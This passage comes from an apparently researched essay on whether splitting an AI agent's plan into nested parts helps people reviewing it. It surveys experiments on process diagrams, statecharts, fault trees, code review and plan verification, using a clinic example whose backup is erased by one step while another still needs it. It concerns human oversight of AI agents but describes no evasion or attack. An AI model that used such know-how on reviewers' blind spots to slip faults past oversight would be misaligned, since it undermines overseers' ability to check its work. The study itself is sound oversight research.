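The consultants had done better with nesting on the same type of question where these 200 people did worse. The result is also a problem for the account based on abstraction and fragmentation, which predicts that the separate view should help with top-level questions and hurt when a question needs both levels. Turetken and colleagues found neither effect. They asked only three questions of each type, so they could have missed small effects. Still, this was a fairer test than looking back at old experiments. Zugal and colleagues had suggested that studies favourable to nesting probably asked more questions that benefit from hiding detail, and that unfavourable studies probably asked more of the other kind. That could be true, but almost any mixture of results would fit this explanation unless somebody classifies the questions in advance, as Turetken and colleagues did.

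The low scores matter as much as the differences. People got about 40% of the questions wrong whichever view they had, even though they could look at the diagram while answering and didn't have to find faults in it.

### Why might separate views do worse?

Turetken and colleagues suggest that a reader who opens a sub-process on its own can't see what comes before or after it, and this context may help her understand the activities inside. The grouped view supports this explanation, because people scored about as well with it as with the flat diagram, even though it had all the same clutter plus the frames.

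They also blame the effort of browsing. To answer a question about one sub-process, a reader has to work out which box to open and then find its contents. If this took much time, people with the separate view should have given fewer correct answers per hour. They gave slightly more, though the difference was far from significant. Browsing could still have hurt them if they tired of opening boxes and settled for an answer too early.

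The medium can't explain the gap between the views, because half of the people with each view read it on paper and half on a screen. But on the first of the two processes, people averaged 6.04 correct answers on paper and 5.47 on a screen (*p* = 0.01), a bigger difference than the one between the flat and separate views. People reading on paper often followed the process with a finger. Turetken and colleagues analysed view and medium separately, so we can't tell from their results whether separate views are especially troublesome on a screen, which is where most people would read an AI agent's plan.

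Knowledge of the notation mattered more than either. Students who got nine or ten of twelve questions right on a process modelling test later scored 11.9 out of 18 on the two processes together, while those who got three or four right scored 10.0. The company's employees were slower than the students but more accurate, even though most knew little about the notation. Turetken and colleagues suggest this was because the employees knew the business, or because they took the exercise more seriously since it resembled part of their job.

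The way a process is divided may also matter. Experts from the company had approved the division into sub-processes, but there's no way to verify that it was the best one. Turetken and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Florian Johannsen and others that compared several divisions of the same processes. Readers understood a process better when its division followed five published conditions for a good decomposition, including that each part should contain closely related things and that the parts should have few connections with one another. The experiment had no flat version, so it doesn't show whether a good division is better than none.

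The consultants' processes also had more than twice as many tasks as the company's, so there was more for nesting to hide. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and the consultants' experiment was small enough that chance may have contributed. A designer who wants to help readers therefore has better evidence for training them, or for printing the diagram, than for collapsing parts of it into closed boxes.

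Experts' preferences are not a reliable substitute for such evidence. In 2013, 15 process-modelling experts told Kathrin Figl and colleagues that they preferred separate diagrams to sub-processes that open in place, partly because separate diagrams look simpler. The 200 readers, however, found separate diagrams the hardest of the three views to understand.

### What eye movements add

Two studies from 2024 used eye tracking to look more closely at what readers do. *Exploring Comprehension Strategies of Modular Process Models* describes an experiment at Ulm and Würzburg in which 25 people used the same three views. The diagrams showed everyday processes, such as buying flowers or refuelling a car, with about 13 activities each. Participants had to find named activities while a headset recorded their gaze.

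Across all six processes, the view made no significant difference to search time, mental load or how understandable people found the diagrams. In two processes, though, people were slower when sub-processes were shown separately. They took about 59 seconds to find the activities in one process with the separate view and 38 seconds with the flat view (*p* = 0.041). In the other process, they took 72 seconds with the separate view and 40 seconds with the flat view (*p* = 0.034). The researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so a few would come out significant by chance.

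A hierarchy should do well at this kind of task, since by the search calculations described earlier, grouping saves time even with only thirteen items. But someone looking for "Prepare food" may have to guess which closed box contains it, and open another after each wrong guess.

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, studied how people combine information from different parts. They divided a logistics process of 41 activities into six side-by-side diagrams with no top level. Data connected the diagrams. For example, once a forklift picks up a container, the container's status changes to "lifted", and only then can the activities in the scanning diagram begin. Participants judged statements about two activities, such as whether one had to come before the other. The two activities were sometimes in the same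 diagram and sometimes in different ones.

People understood less and showed more mental strain when the two activities were in different diagrams. Schreiber and colleagues also separated searching from reasoning by splitting each attempt at the moment the person had found both activities. Both phases took longer with separate diagrams, and reasoning was affected more than searching. A tool that highlights the relevant steps would therefore remove only part of the difficulty.

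The data links are a simple form of interface. Readers could see them and still found it harder to reason across parts. However, Schreiber and colleagues did not compare the nested diagrams with a flat version. Two activities that are far apart in a process may be harder to relate in any format, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions rather than from splitting the diagram.

### Boxes within statecharts

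Software engineers have run similar experiments with statecharts, which are diagrams of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A cash machine, for example, might be waiting for a card or waiting for a PIN. A designer can group several states into one composite state. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments on whether this grouping helps people understand diagrams with 10 to 25 states. The last two columns give the average share of questions that people answered correctly while looking at the diagram.

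| Participants | System | With composite states | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 students, Murcia | Cash machine | 95% | 97% |
| | Phone call | 93% | 95% |
| 178 students, Alicante | Cash machine | 97% | 96% |
| | Phone call | 90% | 95% |
| 14 doctoral students, Ciudad Real | Cash machine | 68% | 80% |
| | Alarm clock | 79% | 87% |
| 13 students, Como | Cash machine | 91% | 92% |
| | Alarm clock | 95% | 87% |
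| 24 professionals, Ciudad Real | Digital watch | 75% | 64% |

People scored higher with flat diagrams in six of the nine comparisons. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues combined the comparisons in a meta-analysis and found that composite states lowered scores by a third of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.333, *p* < 0.001). In the last three experiments, they also took the diagrams away and tested what people remembered and whether they could apply it to new problems. Composite states had no significant overall effect on either.

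The true disadvantage is probably smaller than a third of a standard deviation. In the first comparison, the two groups scored 95% and 97%, but the meta-analysis counts this gap as three standard deviations. The article lists standard deviations below 0.01 for these groups, which is impossible for people who answered six questions each and averaged about 95%. With a realistic spread for that comparison, the combined disadvantage falls to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The combined figure also depends heavily on the 178 students in Alicante, most of whom had first heard of composite states in a short introduction just before the experiment.

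The professionals were the exception, scoring 11 percentage points higher with composite states. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues suspect that people need experience to benefit from a hierarchy, which would fit the evidence from chess players. But there were only 12 professionals in each condition. The benefit is highly significant in the article's main analysis, but the same experiment has a *p* of 0.088 in its meta-analysis, which is more plausible for groups this small with scores this varied. The professionals also had a different system to study and harder tasks, and only half of them had used this family of diagrams in a real project, so experience is one of several possible reasons for their result. They also remembered the system less well if they had studied it with composite states, filling 78% of the gaps in a description of it, compared with 89% for the flat version (*p* = 0.011).

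Adding more levels does not seem to help. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 38 students answered questions about one system drawn with no composite states, with one level of them, or with composite states nested inside others. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues called their findings on nesting depth inconclusive at the time, but later summarised the result as favouring the flat version. Turetken and colleagues cite two further studies, from 2010 and 2015, in which deeper nesting made diagrams harder to understand. This matters for long plans, which need more levels to keep the number of boxes on each level small.

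### A case where hierarchy helped

The result that most favors hierarchy comes from software architecture. Stevanetic, Javed and Zdun (2015), in *The Impact of Hierarchies on the Architecture-level Software Understandability*, gave three groups the source code of a large system and a diagram of its components. One group's diagram showed the components at every level of the hierarchy, another's showed only the smallest components, and the third's showed only the largest. When participants identified the parts of the system that answered a question, those who saw all the levels found more of the right parts and picked fewer wrong ones.

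This does not necessarily conflict with the results for process diagrams. The successful diagram kept all the levels in view, so it was more like the grouped view in the experiment by Turetken and colleagues than the separate one. Its readers were also searching a large body of code, and the upper levels could help them find the right area, whereas readers in the process experiments had only the diagram to read.

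An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers suggests that the choice of components also matters. Stevanetic and Zdun (2014) compared three diagrams of one system that differed in how finely they divided it. People understood the system best when each component matched one of its relevant functions. They did worse with a coarser diagram that combined functions and with a finer one that split them across components. This suggests that reviewers would understand a plan best if each box served one purpose they recognised.

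For a plan that fits on one large sheet or screen, the grouped view looks like the safer choice. It shows which steps belong together and keeps every step visible, and none of these experiments found that it lowered scores. It is less useful for a plan of a thousand steps, which nobody could read on one sheet. The largest process tested had 120 tasks, so these experiments can't show how separate views compare with a flat plan that is too long to take in.

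### The questions told readers where to look

The researchers also tried to remove faults from their diagrams. Zugal and colleagues corrected errors in the original processes before using them, and Turetken and colleagues had modelling experts and company staff check their diagrams. This was sensible, since a faulty diagram could make it unclear which answers were right, but it meant that participants never had to decide whether a process would work.

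A comprehension question also identifies what to check, which a reviewer would otherwise have to work out herself. Anyone who reads "Must 'Write code' happen before 'Merge fix'?" knows which two activities to compare and that their order may matter. The clinic's manager gets no such question when she reviews the plan. A nested view might help her answer a question about the backup without helping her think of that question.

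The diagrams in the experiment by Zugal and colleagues could not have contained the clinic's fault in its original form. Their notation requires every sub-process to run in isolation, so no rule may link an activity inside one box directly to an activity inside another. To forbid wiping the spare disk while step 3.4 might still need it, a modeler would have to apply the rule to whole boxes or draw the boxes differently. An AI agent that writes its plan as a list of tasks has no such restriction, and can put two steps that depend on each other in different parts of the plan without mentioning the connection. To learn whether reviewers notice, researchers have to plant faults in the material and count how many people find them.

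## Which errors do people miss when they look at one part at a time?

A plan can be wrong because it lacks a step. The clinic's plan, for instance, has no step for teaching the receptionists to use the new software. All sixteen steps could work perfectly, and the clinic would still reopen with nobody who knew how to book an appointment. However carefully the manager reads those steps, she won't find this error unless she thinks of the missing step herself.

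Psychologists measured how well people notice omissions decades before AI agents existed. Software engineers have since studied a different kind of fault, in which all the pieces are in the text but far apart.

### Branches missing from a tree

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how something could fail. The failure goes at the top, with its main causes below it and more specific causes below those. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the main branches.

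Someone who sees a shortened tree should count the missing causes under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and another 7.8% to all other problems. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under all other problems, but they put 14.0% there.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" with full adjustment | "Other" in fact | Missing share moved to "other" |
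|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column compares the actual rise in "other" with the rise that full adjustment would have required. People spread the shortfall over the branches they could see, even though the instructions warned that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

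The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. They moved 41% of the missing share, against 16% for students who saw the same tree. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 16 mechanics in that group and 13 in the comparison group. Its direction agrees with *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the same bias among hospitality managers in 1988.

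Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that a reader may think of a missing cause but count it under a branch that is still there. This is easy to do with this tree, which lists a faulty ignition switch under the starting system rather than the ignition system. Edward Hirt and John Castellan had argued in 1988 that people stretch the remaining categories in this way. If so, people forget less than it appears from the numbers. Credibility means that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

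The 46.8% benchmark is only an estimate by other students, because the experiment had no record of how often each cause really stops a car. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued, with evidence from many experiments, that people judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Students with the full tree may therefore have overrated the causes it listed, and those with a shortened tree may have been more accurate than they appear. Either way, the estimates depended heavily on which branches the researchers drew.

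A follow-up study found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. A manager who reads an incomplete list of what could go wrong with her clinic's new software might be similarly reassured.

None of this proves that hierarchy makes omissions harder to notice. Slovic and colleagues did not compare the tree with a flat list of causes, and a list with gaps might mislead people just as much. They also asked people for percentages rather than what was missing, and asking directly might have worked better. But deleting one branch of a tree also removes every specific cause under it.

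### One idea spread over distant places

In 1986 Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway described delocalised plans in computer programs. By a plan they meant a standard way of achieving some goal in code, such as keeping a count, and a delocalised plan is one whose parts are scattered through the program. The program might set the count to zero near the top, add to it somewhere in the middle and print it at the end. A programmer who reads only the middle has to guess from the surrounding lines what the addition is for. The steps involving the clinic's backup are scattered in the same way. The agent's plan creates the backup in step 1.3, relies on it in step 3.4 and destroys it in step 4.2.

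Object-oriented programming, which became dominant in the 1990s, spreads related code even more widely. Programmers divide the software into classes, units that combine some data with the operations on it, and the code in one class constantly uses operations from others. To understand one line, a reader may need to know what an operation in another class does. The division is still sensible, because it lets programmers change one class without reading all the others.

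In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood studied which faults in object-oriented code are hardest to find. They had 47 third-year computer science students inspect code that contained 20 defects, some planted and some natural. Nine of the defects were delocalised, meaning that a reader had to understand something outside the class she was inspecting to find them. On average, 51% of the students found each delocalised defect, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Every student missed the same two defects, both of them delocalised.

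Every student found one of the delocalised defects, so distance alone does not explain which defects were hard to find. The researchers also identified delocalisation during the analysis, while looking for what the hard defects had in common, so the comparison is weaker than a test planned in advance. But in their next experiment they planted equal numbers of both kinds, and the delocalised defects were again harder to find.

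That experiment, with 64 students, tested a remedy. Some students read the code in a set order, starting with the classes that depended least on others. After reading each operation, they wrote a brief specification of what it did, but not how, so that they could later consult it instead of reopening the code. In effect, they were writing the missing interfaces. They found slightly more defects on average than students who read the code however they liked, but the difference was not significant. As a group, the specification writers found every defect, while the other students missed some. This hints that several reviewers who write specifications might do well by pooling their findings, though the researchers didn't test this.

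*Further investigations into the development and evaluation of reading techniques* compared this method with two others. One was a checklist of questions, such as whether each operation matched its specification. The other had readers follow a scenario, such as a customer cancelling a flight booking, through all the code it involved. The number of defects people found differed significantly between the techniques and was highest with the checklist. The checklist had an advantage, because the researchers had written it after seeing which defects people missed in the two earlier experiments. The comparison also covered all kinds of defects, so it does not show that a checklist is best for delocalised ones.

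Like the questions in the diagram experiments, a checklist gives reviewers a hint about what to compare. A reviewer given the question "Does any step delete something that another step needs?" would probably find the clinic's fault quickly. But someone has to have thought of the question first, usually because a similar plan went wrong before.

Following a scenario suits faults that depend on timing. According to *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, a reader must cope with delocalisation and with the difference between how code looks on the page and what happens when it runs. The clinic's plan has a similar gap. The clinic wipes the disk on day two but may need the backup on any day up to day seven, although a reader would naturally assume that step 4.2 happens after step 3.4 because it comes later on the page. A manager who traced a failure on day five from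 one event to the next would have to ask what had already happened to the disk.

### Does it help to split a change in two?

Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change before adding it to a shared program, and many guides advise keeping each change small and limited to one purpose. This advice is a form of hierarchical decomposition. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested it with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students.

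The program was a version of an arcade game, about 3,000 lines long. Participants first added three features to get to know it, then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. The changes had two purposes. They gave one enemy a new way of choosing its moves, and they moved some code that all the enemies used into one shared place. Half of the reviewers received everything as a single change, and half received one change for each purpose. The researchers had planted three errors, so each group of 14 could make up to 42 correct finds.

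| Outcome | One combined change | Two separate changes | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Reviewers with separate changes raised fewer false alarms, which is useful because someone has to investigate each one. They found no more errors than the other group and understood the purpose of the changes no better, but they said the work was better organised.

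The experiment was too small to show that splitting is harmless. Given the averages and spreads that di Biase and colleagues report, splitting could plausibly lead each reviewer to find anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more of the three errors. The result for false alarms rests on seven comments in all, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested. An earlier study by Yida Tao and Sunghun Kim was more favourable to splitting: students answered review questions better when the researchers had separated the changes, and took about as long.

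Screen recordings suggest why false alarms dropped. Reviewers who received the changes separately opened more related files to see what else used the code they were reviewing. One reviewer of the combined change wrongly objected that only one class used a certain operation. Splitting the work seems to have made people look further outside the piece they were reading, which they could do because they had access to the whole program. A reviewer who can see only one piece would lose this benefit.

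The split was also close to ideal, because the two purposes had little to do with each other and the same person reviewed both changes. Teams that break one large feature into a series of small changes, each building on the one before, can't avoid separating related code. An error there might lie in how the fifth change uses something from the second.

### Working memory and delocalised defects

Even a reviewer with the whole change in front of her must remember one part while reading another. If working memory limits her, people with more of it should be better at finding delocalised defects, and memory should matter less for defects in one place. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested this prediction with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each person reviewed a small change to a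 text editor and then two larger ones, with these contents:

| Change | Lines shown | All errors | Delocalised errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Larger, mostly reorganised code | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Larger, new search feature | 233 | 10 | 3 |

The small change, which let users rearrange the columns in a list of files, contained an example of each kind of error. One part of the code defined an operation for moving a column, which expected the old position followed by the new one. Another part called it with the new position first. Each part looks normal alone, so a reader has to compare them to see that the order is wrong. The change also had two checks with incorrect limits, which a reader could spot without looking at any other code.

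Forty-five of the developers also took a memory test in which they did sums while trying to remember letters. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects, though the association was moderate and other factors influenced it. Scores had almost no association with how many other defects they found.

People who score high on memory tests also tend to do well on tests of general intelligence, so memory itself may not be the cause. But intelligence should also help people find defects confined to one place, and memory scores made hardly any difference for those. This makes memory a more plausible explanation, though six delocalised defects are not many for measuring individual ability. Baum and colleagues also conclude that people with average memories can still be useful reviewers.

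The researchers also found that people detect errors more reliably in small changes. For a fair comparison, they looked at one type of error, values passed in the wrong order, which they had planted in the small change and in one of the larger ones. Developers were more likely to find it in the small change. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so they may have been tired by the time they reached the others, although they were also less familiar with the program at the start.

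Cutting a large change into small ones may not have the same effect. The 31-line change contained both halves of its delocalised error, the definition and the call. If someone had split the change between them and given each part to a different reviewer, neither reviewer could have found the error, however good their memory. Smaller pieces are easier to read, but each cut risks separating two lines that a reviewer needs to compare.

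A milder alternative is to keep the change whole and show its parts in a better order. Baum and colleagues propose putting related parts as close together as possible, ideally on the same screen, and giving readers information before they need it. Their experiment compared good and bad orders but could not establish whether order affects how efficiently people find errors.

The order in which a review tool lists files influences where people look. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the top file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. In an experiment published the same year, Enrico Fregnan, Bacchelli and others planted two unrelated errors in different files and varied which file came last. Position made no difference for one error, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file was last. A reviewer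 can therefore miss a local error because of where its file is in the list.

The people in these experiments reviewed human-written code in amounts they could finish in one sitting. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner who produces at least 10,000 lines a week with coding agents. That is a hundred changes of the size di Biase and colleagues used, and a reviewer who treated each change as a separate job would never compare it with the others.

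### Looking through a keyhole

Designers of control rooms faced a similar problem when computer screens began to replace walls of dials. On a traditional panel, each instrument has a fixed place, and an operator reading one can notice another out of the corner of her eye. A screen shows only a small part of the information at a time. David Woods, who has studied how people operate nuclear plants and other complicated systems, compared using a screen to looking into a room through a keyhole. The viewer sees one part clearly but gets no signal when something important happens elsewhere, and she may lose track of where she is.

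In nested diagrams, the split-attention effect makes combining the pieces tiring, but the reader knows which pieces to combine. The keyhole adds a further problem, because an operator who has the wrong screen open may not know that there is anything to combine. She must decide where to look next using only what she can see now, and the information that would prompt her to look elsewhere is on a display she can't see.

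Woods proposed designing displays so that people can more easily carry their understanding from one to the next, a property he named visual momentum in 1984. He borrowed the idea from film, where a good cut keeps viewers oriented. Designers can keep an overview visible, repeat landmarks on several screens, or make displays overlap slightly at their edges. For the clinic's plan, a strip along the top of every box might list the things that several boxes share, including the spare disk, with the day on which each step uses them. The manager would then see when every step uses the disk while reading any one part of the plan.

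People also find their own ways to avoid switching between partial views. Richard Cook and Woods watched anaesthetists begin using a computerised monitor that combined several instruments on one screen, with menus and windows to choose what appeared. Finding the right window took attention away from the patient, so the anaesthetists arranged the display in advance and avoided changing it at busy moments in an operation. They gave up much of the system's flexibility to get back something like a fixed panel.

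Woods based the keyhole idea mainly on observation and analysis of how people use displays, so it includes no estimate of how many errors a keyhole causes. The idea also comes from monitoring, where conditions change while the operator is looking elsewhere. A written plan stays the same while the manager reads it, and she can go back to earlier parts. The comparison fits better once an agent starts carrying out the plan, because a step can then go wrong in a box she has already closed.

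Putting everything in view doesn't solve the problem either. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979, operators worked at conventional panels, and more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Slovic and colleagues mention the control room's design as one reason the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong. Reviewers might similarly miss the one dangerous step in a flat plan of a thousand steps.

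### Local, omitted and cross-part errors

Splitting a plan affects a reviewer's chances differently depending on the error. The clinic's plan could contain all three kinds.

| Error | Example | What the reviewer has to do | Probable effect of reading in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Step 2.2 swaps the day and the month | Read one box attentively | Helps if she would otherwise tire before reaching it |
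| Omitted | No step teaches the receptionists the new software | Think of something that isn't there | Makes a missing box nobody's responsibility |
| Cross-part | Step 4.2 erases the backup that step 3.4 needs | Compare steps in different boxes | Hurts, and rules out detection if nobody sees all the relevant steps |

The evidence that splitting helps people find local errors is reasonable but indirect. People find more errors in small changes and can overlook a file at the end of a long list, but in the one experiment that divided a change, reviewers found no more errors than those who saw the change whole. Splitting probably helps most when the whole is too long for anyone to read properly, whereas the changes in that experiment took less than 15 minutes to review.

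Whether a reviewer notices an omission depends partly on where the missing item belongs. If box 1 had no step for testing the backup, a technician who reviewed only that box could well notice, because she knows what making a backup involves. The missing training is harder to notice because it would belong in a box of its own. The technician, the records clerk, the supplier and the privacy officer can each truthfully say that their own box is complete. Someone has to review the top level by itself and ask what else a clinic needs when it changes software. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this reviewer should write down the boxes she expects before she sees the agent's, because the agent's boxes will otherwise shape what she thinks of. This precaution takes little effort, but those experiments did not test it.

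Splitting a plan does the most harm when an error spans more than one part, and some of these errors are harder to find from the page than others. Both halves of the column-moving error were on the page, so a reader could find it by comparing them. Slovic and colleagues describe engineering failures in which the connection was much less obvious. Designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran close together. An engineer could have checked the drawings for each cooling system separately and found nothing wrong, unless the drawings also showed which other cables shared the route.

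## When does checking every part show that the whole plan is right?

Even if the clinic's four specialists never made a mistake, they would approve a plan that wipes the backup on day two. To prove that the whole plan works, somebody must also check that the parts fit together. Researchers who build automatic planners and researchers who prove programs correct have both worked out what that check involves.

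### How many relations lie inside a box?

Only 24 of the 120 pairs of steps in the clinic's plan lie inside a box. In a plan of *n* steps with *b* steps in every box, each step has *n* − 1 possible partners, and *b* − 1 of them are in its own box, so the share of pairs inside boxes is (*b* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With boxes of four, that share is 20% for the clinic's 16 steps, about 5% for 64 steps, and about 0.3% for 1,024 steps. The share is smaller for groups of three steps, like the one behind the clinic's fault. Only 16 of the plan's 560 groups of three lie inside one box.

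Extra levels help less than one might expect, because most pairs of steps still appear together only at the top of the tree. In a 64-step plan with four branches at every level, each step shares its smallest box with 3 others and the next box up with 12 more. It shares only the top level with the remaining 48. About three-quarters of all pairs can therefore be checked together only at the top, where the reviewer sees four short descriptions instead of 64 steps.

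Most pairs of steps in a plan are unrelated, which is why people can split a plan into parts at all. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly while the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example was a building divided into rooms, with each room divided into cubicles. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly through the thicker walls between rooms. Someone can predict the temperatures in one room a few minutes ahead without knowing anything about the next room. To predict them a day ahead, she also needs to know the average temperatures of the neighbouring rooms, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

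The clinic's fault fits this description well. On day one, box 4 has no effect on the backup that box 3 relies on. The tie between them matters only later, so a reviewer who treats weak or slow ties as absent will miss it.

A large mathematical proof gives some idea of how sparse the ties between parts can be. In 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to put part of a very long proof into a form that a computer can check. The resulting network had 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩 [Han], 2026). That is about six dependencies per statement, or 0.04% of the possible pairs. But the longest chain of dependencies ran through 458 levels, so a mistake in one statement could affect others hundreds of levels away.

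A proof has to cite everything it relies on, but the author of a plan can leave out a dependency. The 64-step plan has 1,920 pairs of steps that are in different boxes. If just 1% of those pairs matter, someone has to find about 19 relations between steps.

### Can someone always fill in the details?

Reviewers often approve the top level of a plan first and leave the details until later. Hierarchical planning programs work in a similar order. They find a rough plan that ignores some conditions, then add the missing steps. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, defined a property that makes this order safe. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, for any problem that has a detailed solution, the planner can fill in every rough solution without going back to change it.

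A longer paper by the same researchers, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, uses the example of a robot that moves between rooms. The rough plan lists the moves from one room to the next, regardless of whether the doors are open. In the detailed plan, the robot opens each door, goes through and closes it. This works as long as the robot can open every door. If one of two routes has a locked door with no key, a rough plan through that door looks as good as the other, but the robot can't complete it.

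Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet in practice. In their experiments, hierarchies helped only when the planner could complete most of its rough plans, and sometimes slowed it down otherwise. They also calculated how the search grows when the gaps in a rough plan affect one another. If filling one gap takes *k* steps with *b* options for each, the search grows as *b*<sup>*k*</sup>. Filling *j* independent gaps takes *j* times as long, but if all of them interact, the search can grow as *b*<sup>*jk*</sup>. With three gaps, four steps in each and three options per step, there are 243 possibilities to search if the gaps are independent and up to 531,441 if they all interact.

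The property guarantees only that some correct way to fill in the plan exists, which isn't enough for a reviewer. The clinic's top level would pass that test, since the agent could have postponed the wipe to day eight, but the agent's actual steps are still wrong. To approve the four boxes without reading the steps, the manager would need to know that every way of filling them in works.

### Sub-plans that undo each other

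Planning researchers call it a threat when one sub-plan may undo something that another needs. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) showed how to find threats without reading all the details. Its example is a factory with three managers. One makes parts on two machines, another services those machines, which puts them out of use for a while, and the third moves stock. All three compete for the same transport vehicles. Each manager's plan is a tree, and some of its branches are alternatives, such as making a part on one machine or the other.

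The method first builds a summary of each plan from the bottom up. The summary lists everything the plan might need or change, whichever branches the manager chooses, and marks whether each item *must* occur or only *may*. It also records whether a condition has to hold at the start, at the end or throughout. A coordinator then applies two tests to the summaries:

- CanAnyWay: the plans succeed whichever branches the managers choose.
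- MightSomeWay: at least one combination of choices might succeed.

If the three managers may start whenever they like, their plans fail CanAnyWay, because servicing could take a machine out of use while production needs it. They still pass MightSomeWay. The coordinator can make the plans safe by requiring servicing to finish before production starts, and production to finish before anyone moves stock. The plans then pass CanAnyWay without anyone having to look at the details inside them, but only one manager works at a time. If that is too slow, the coordinator can look one level down in the plans for a safe way to overlap the work.

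The clinic's plan passes MightSomeWay and fails CanAnyWay. Box 4 *must* erase the backup, but box 3 only *may* need it, because the new software might run without a fault. A reviewer who asks whether the plan could work will correctly answer yes. In the factory, a manager can avoid some conflicts by choosing the other machine, but the clinic can't choose whether its software fails. Its plan therefore has to pass CanAnyWay, the stricter test.

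Summaries are useful only if they are short. Clement and colleagues found that summaries can greatly speed up planning if the planner can resolve conflicts near the top of the tree, the summaries contain less at higher levels, or some branches create fewer threats than others. If none of these conditions holds, the summaries don't speed up planning and may add work. Likewise, if box 1's interface takes as many lines as its four steps, the manager may as well read the steps.

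Plans rarely come with such summaries, either. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) notes that plan designers generally don't state what the upper-level steps need and change, and it offers techniques for extracting this information automatically from the plan's details. An overseer could have a program do the same, so that the clinic's interfaces would not depend on the agent that overlooked the conflict.

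### What one part may assume about another

People who prove programs correct write ⟨*P*⟩ *X* ⟨*Q*⟩ for the claim that if a system containing part *X* satisfies *P*, it also satisfies *Q*. *P* is what the part assumes, and *Q* is what it guarantees. Hence the name for this method, assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a simple rule for joining two such claims:

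If ⟨*P*⟩ *X*₁ ⟨*I*⟩ and ⟨*I*⟩ *X*₂ ⟨*Q*⟩, then ⟨*P*⟩ *X*₁ and *X*₂ together ⟨*Q*⟩.

Here *I* is the interface. Whoever checks *X*₂ can rely on *I* without knowing how *X*₁ achieves it.

An interface can be much simpler than the part it describes. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) discusses two processes that find the largest number that divides both *a* and *b*. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. If *a* starts at 12 and *b* at 8, *a* falls to 4, then *b* falls to 4, which is the answer. Suppose a programmer rewrites the first process to copy *b* and then, in a separate step, subtract the copy from *a*. The subtraction would be wrong if *b* changed between the two steps. To rule this out, a checker needs to know only that the other process doesn't change *b* while *a* is larger.

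Problems arise when two parts each assume what the other guarantees. For example, the clinic's records clerk might promise to finish the conversion once the supplier has tested the new software, while the supplier promises to test it once the clerk has finished. Each could keep their promise, but neither ever starts. Rushby's counterexample has the same form. Two numbers, *x* and *y*, start at 0. One part waits until *y* equals 1 before setting *x* to 1, and the other waits until *x* equals 1 before setting *y* to 1, so both numbers stay at 0.

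Circular assumptions are safe if the guarantees only forbid things. Suppose the clerk promises not to alter the old files unless the supplier has already done so, and the supplier makes the same promise about the clerk. Whoever altered the files first would break their promise, so if both keep their promises, neither alters the files. Abadi and Lamport point out that this argument works for any guarantee that a part can break only at some particular moment. It fails for a promise to do something eventually, because a part that never acts doesn't break that promise at any particular moment.

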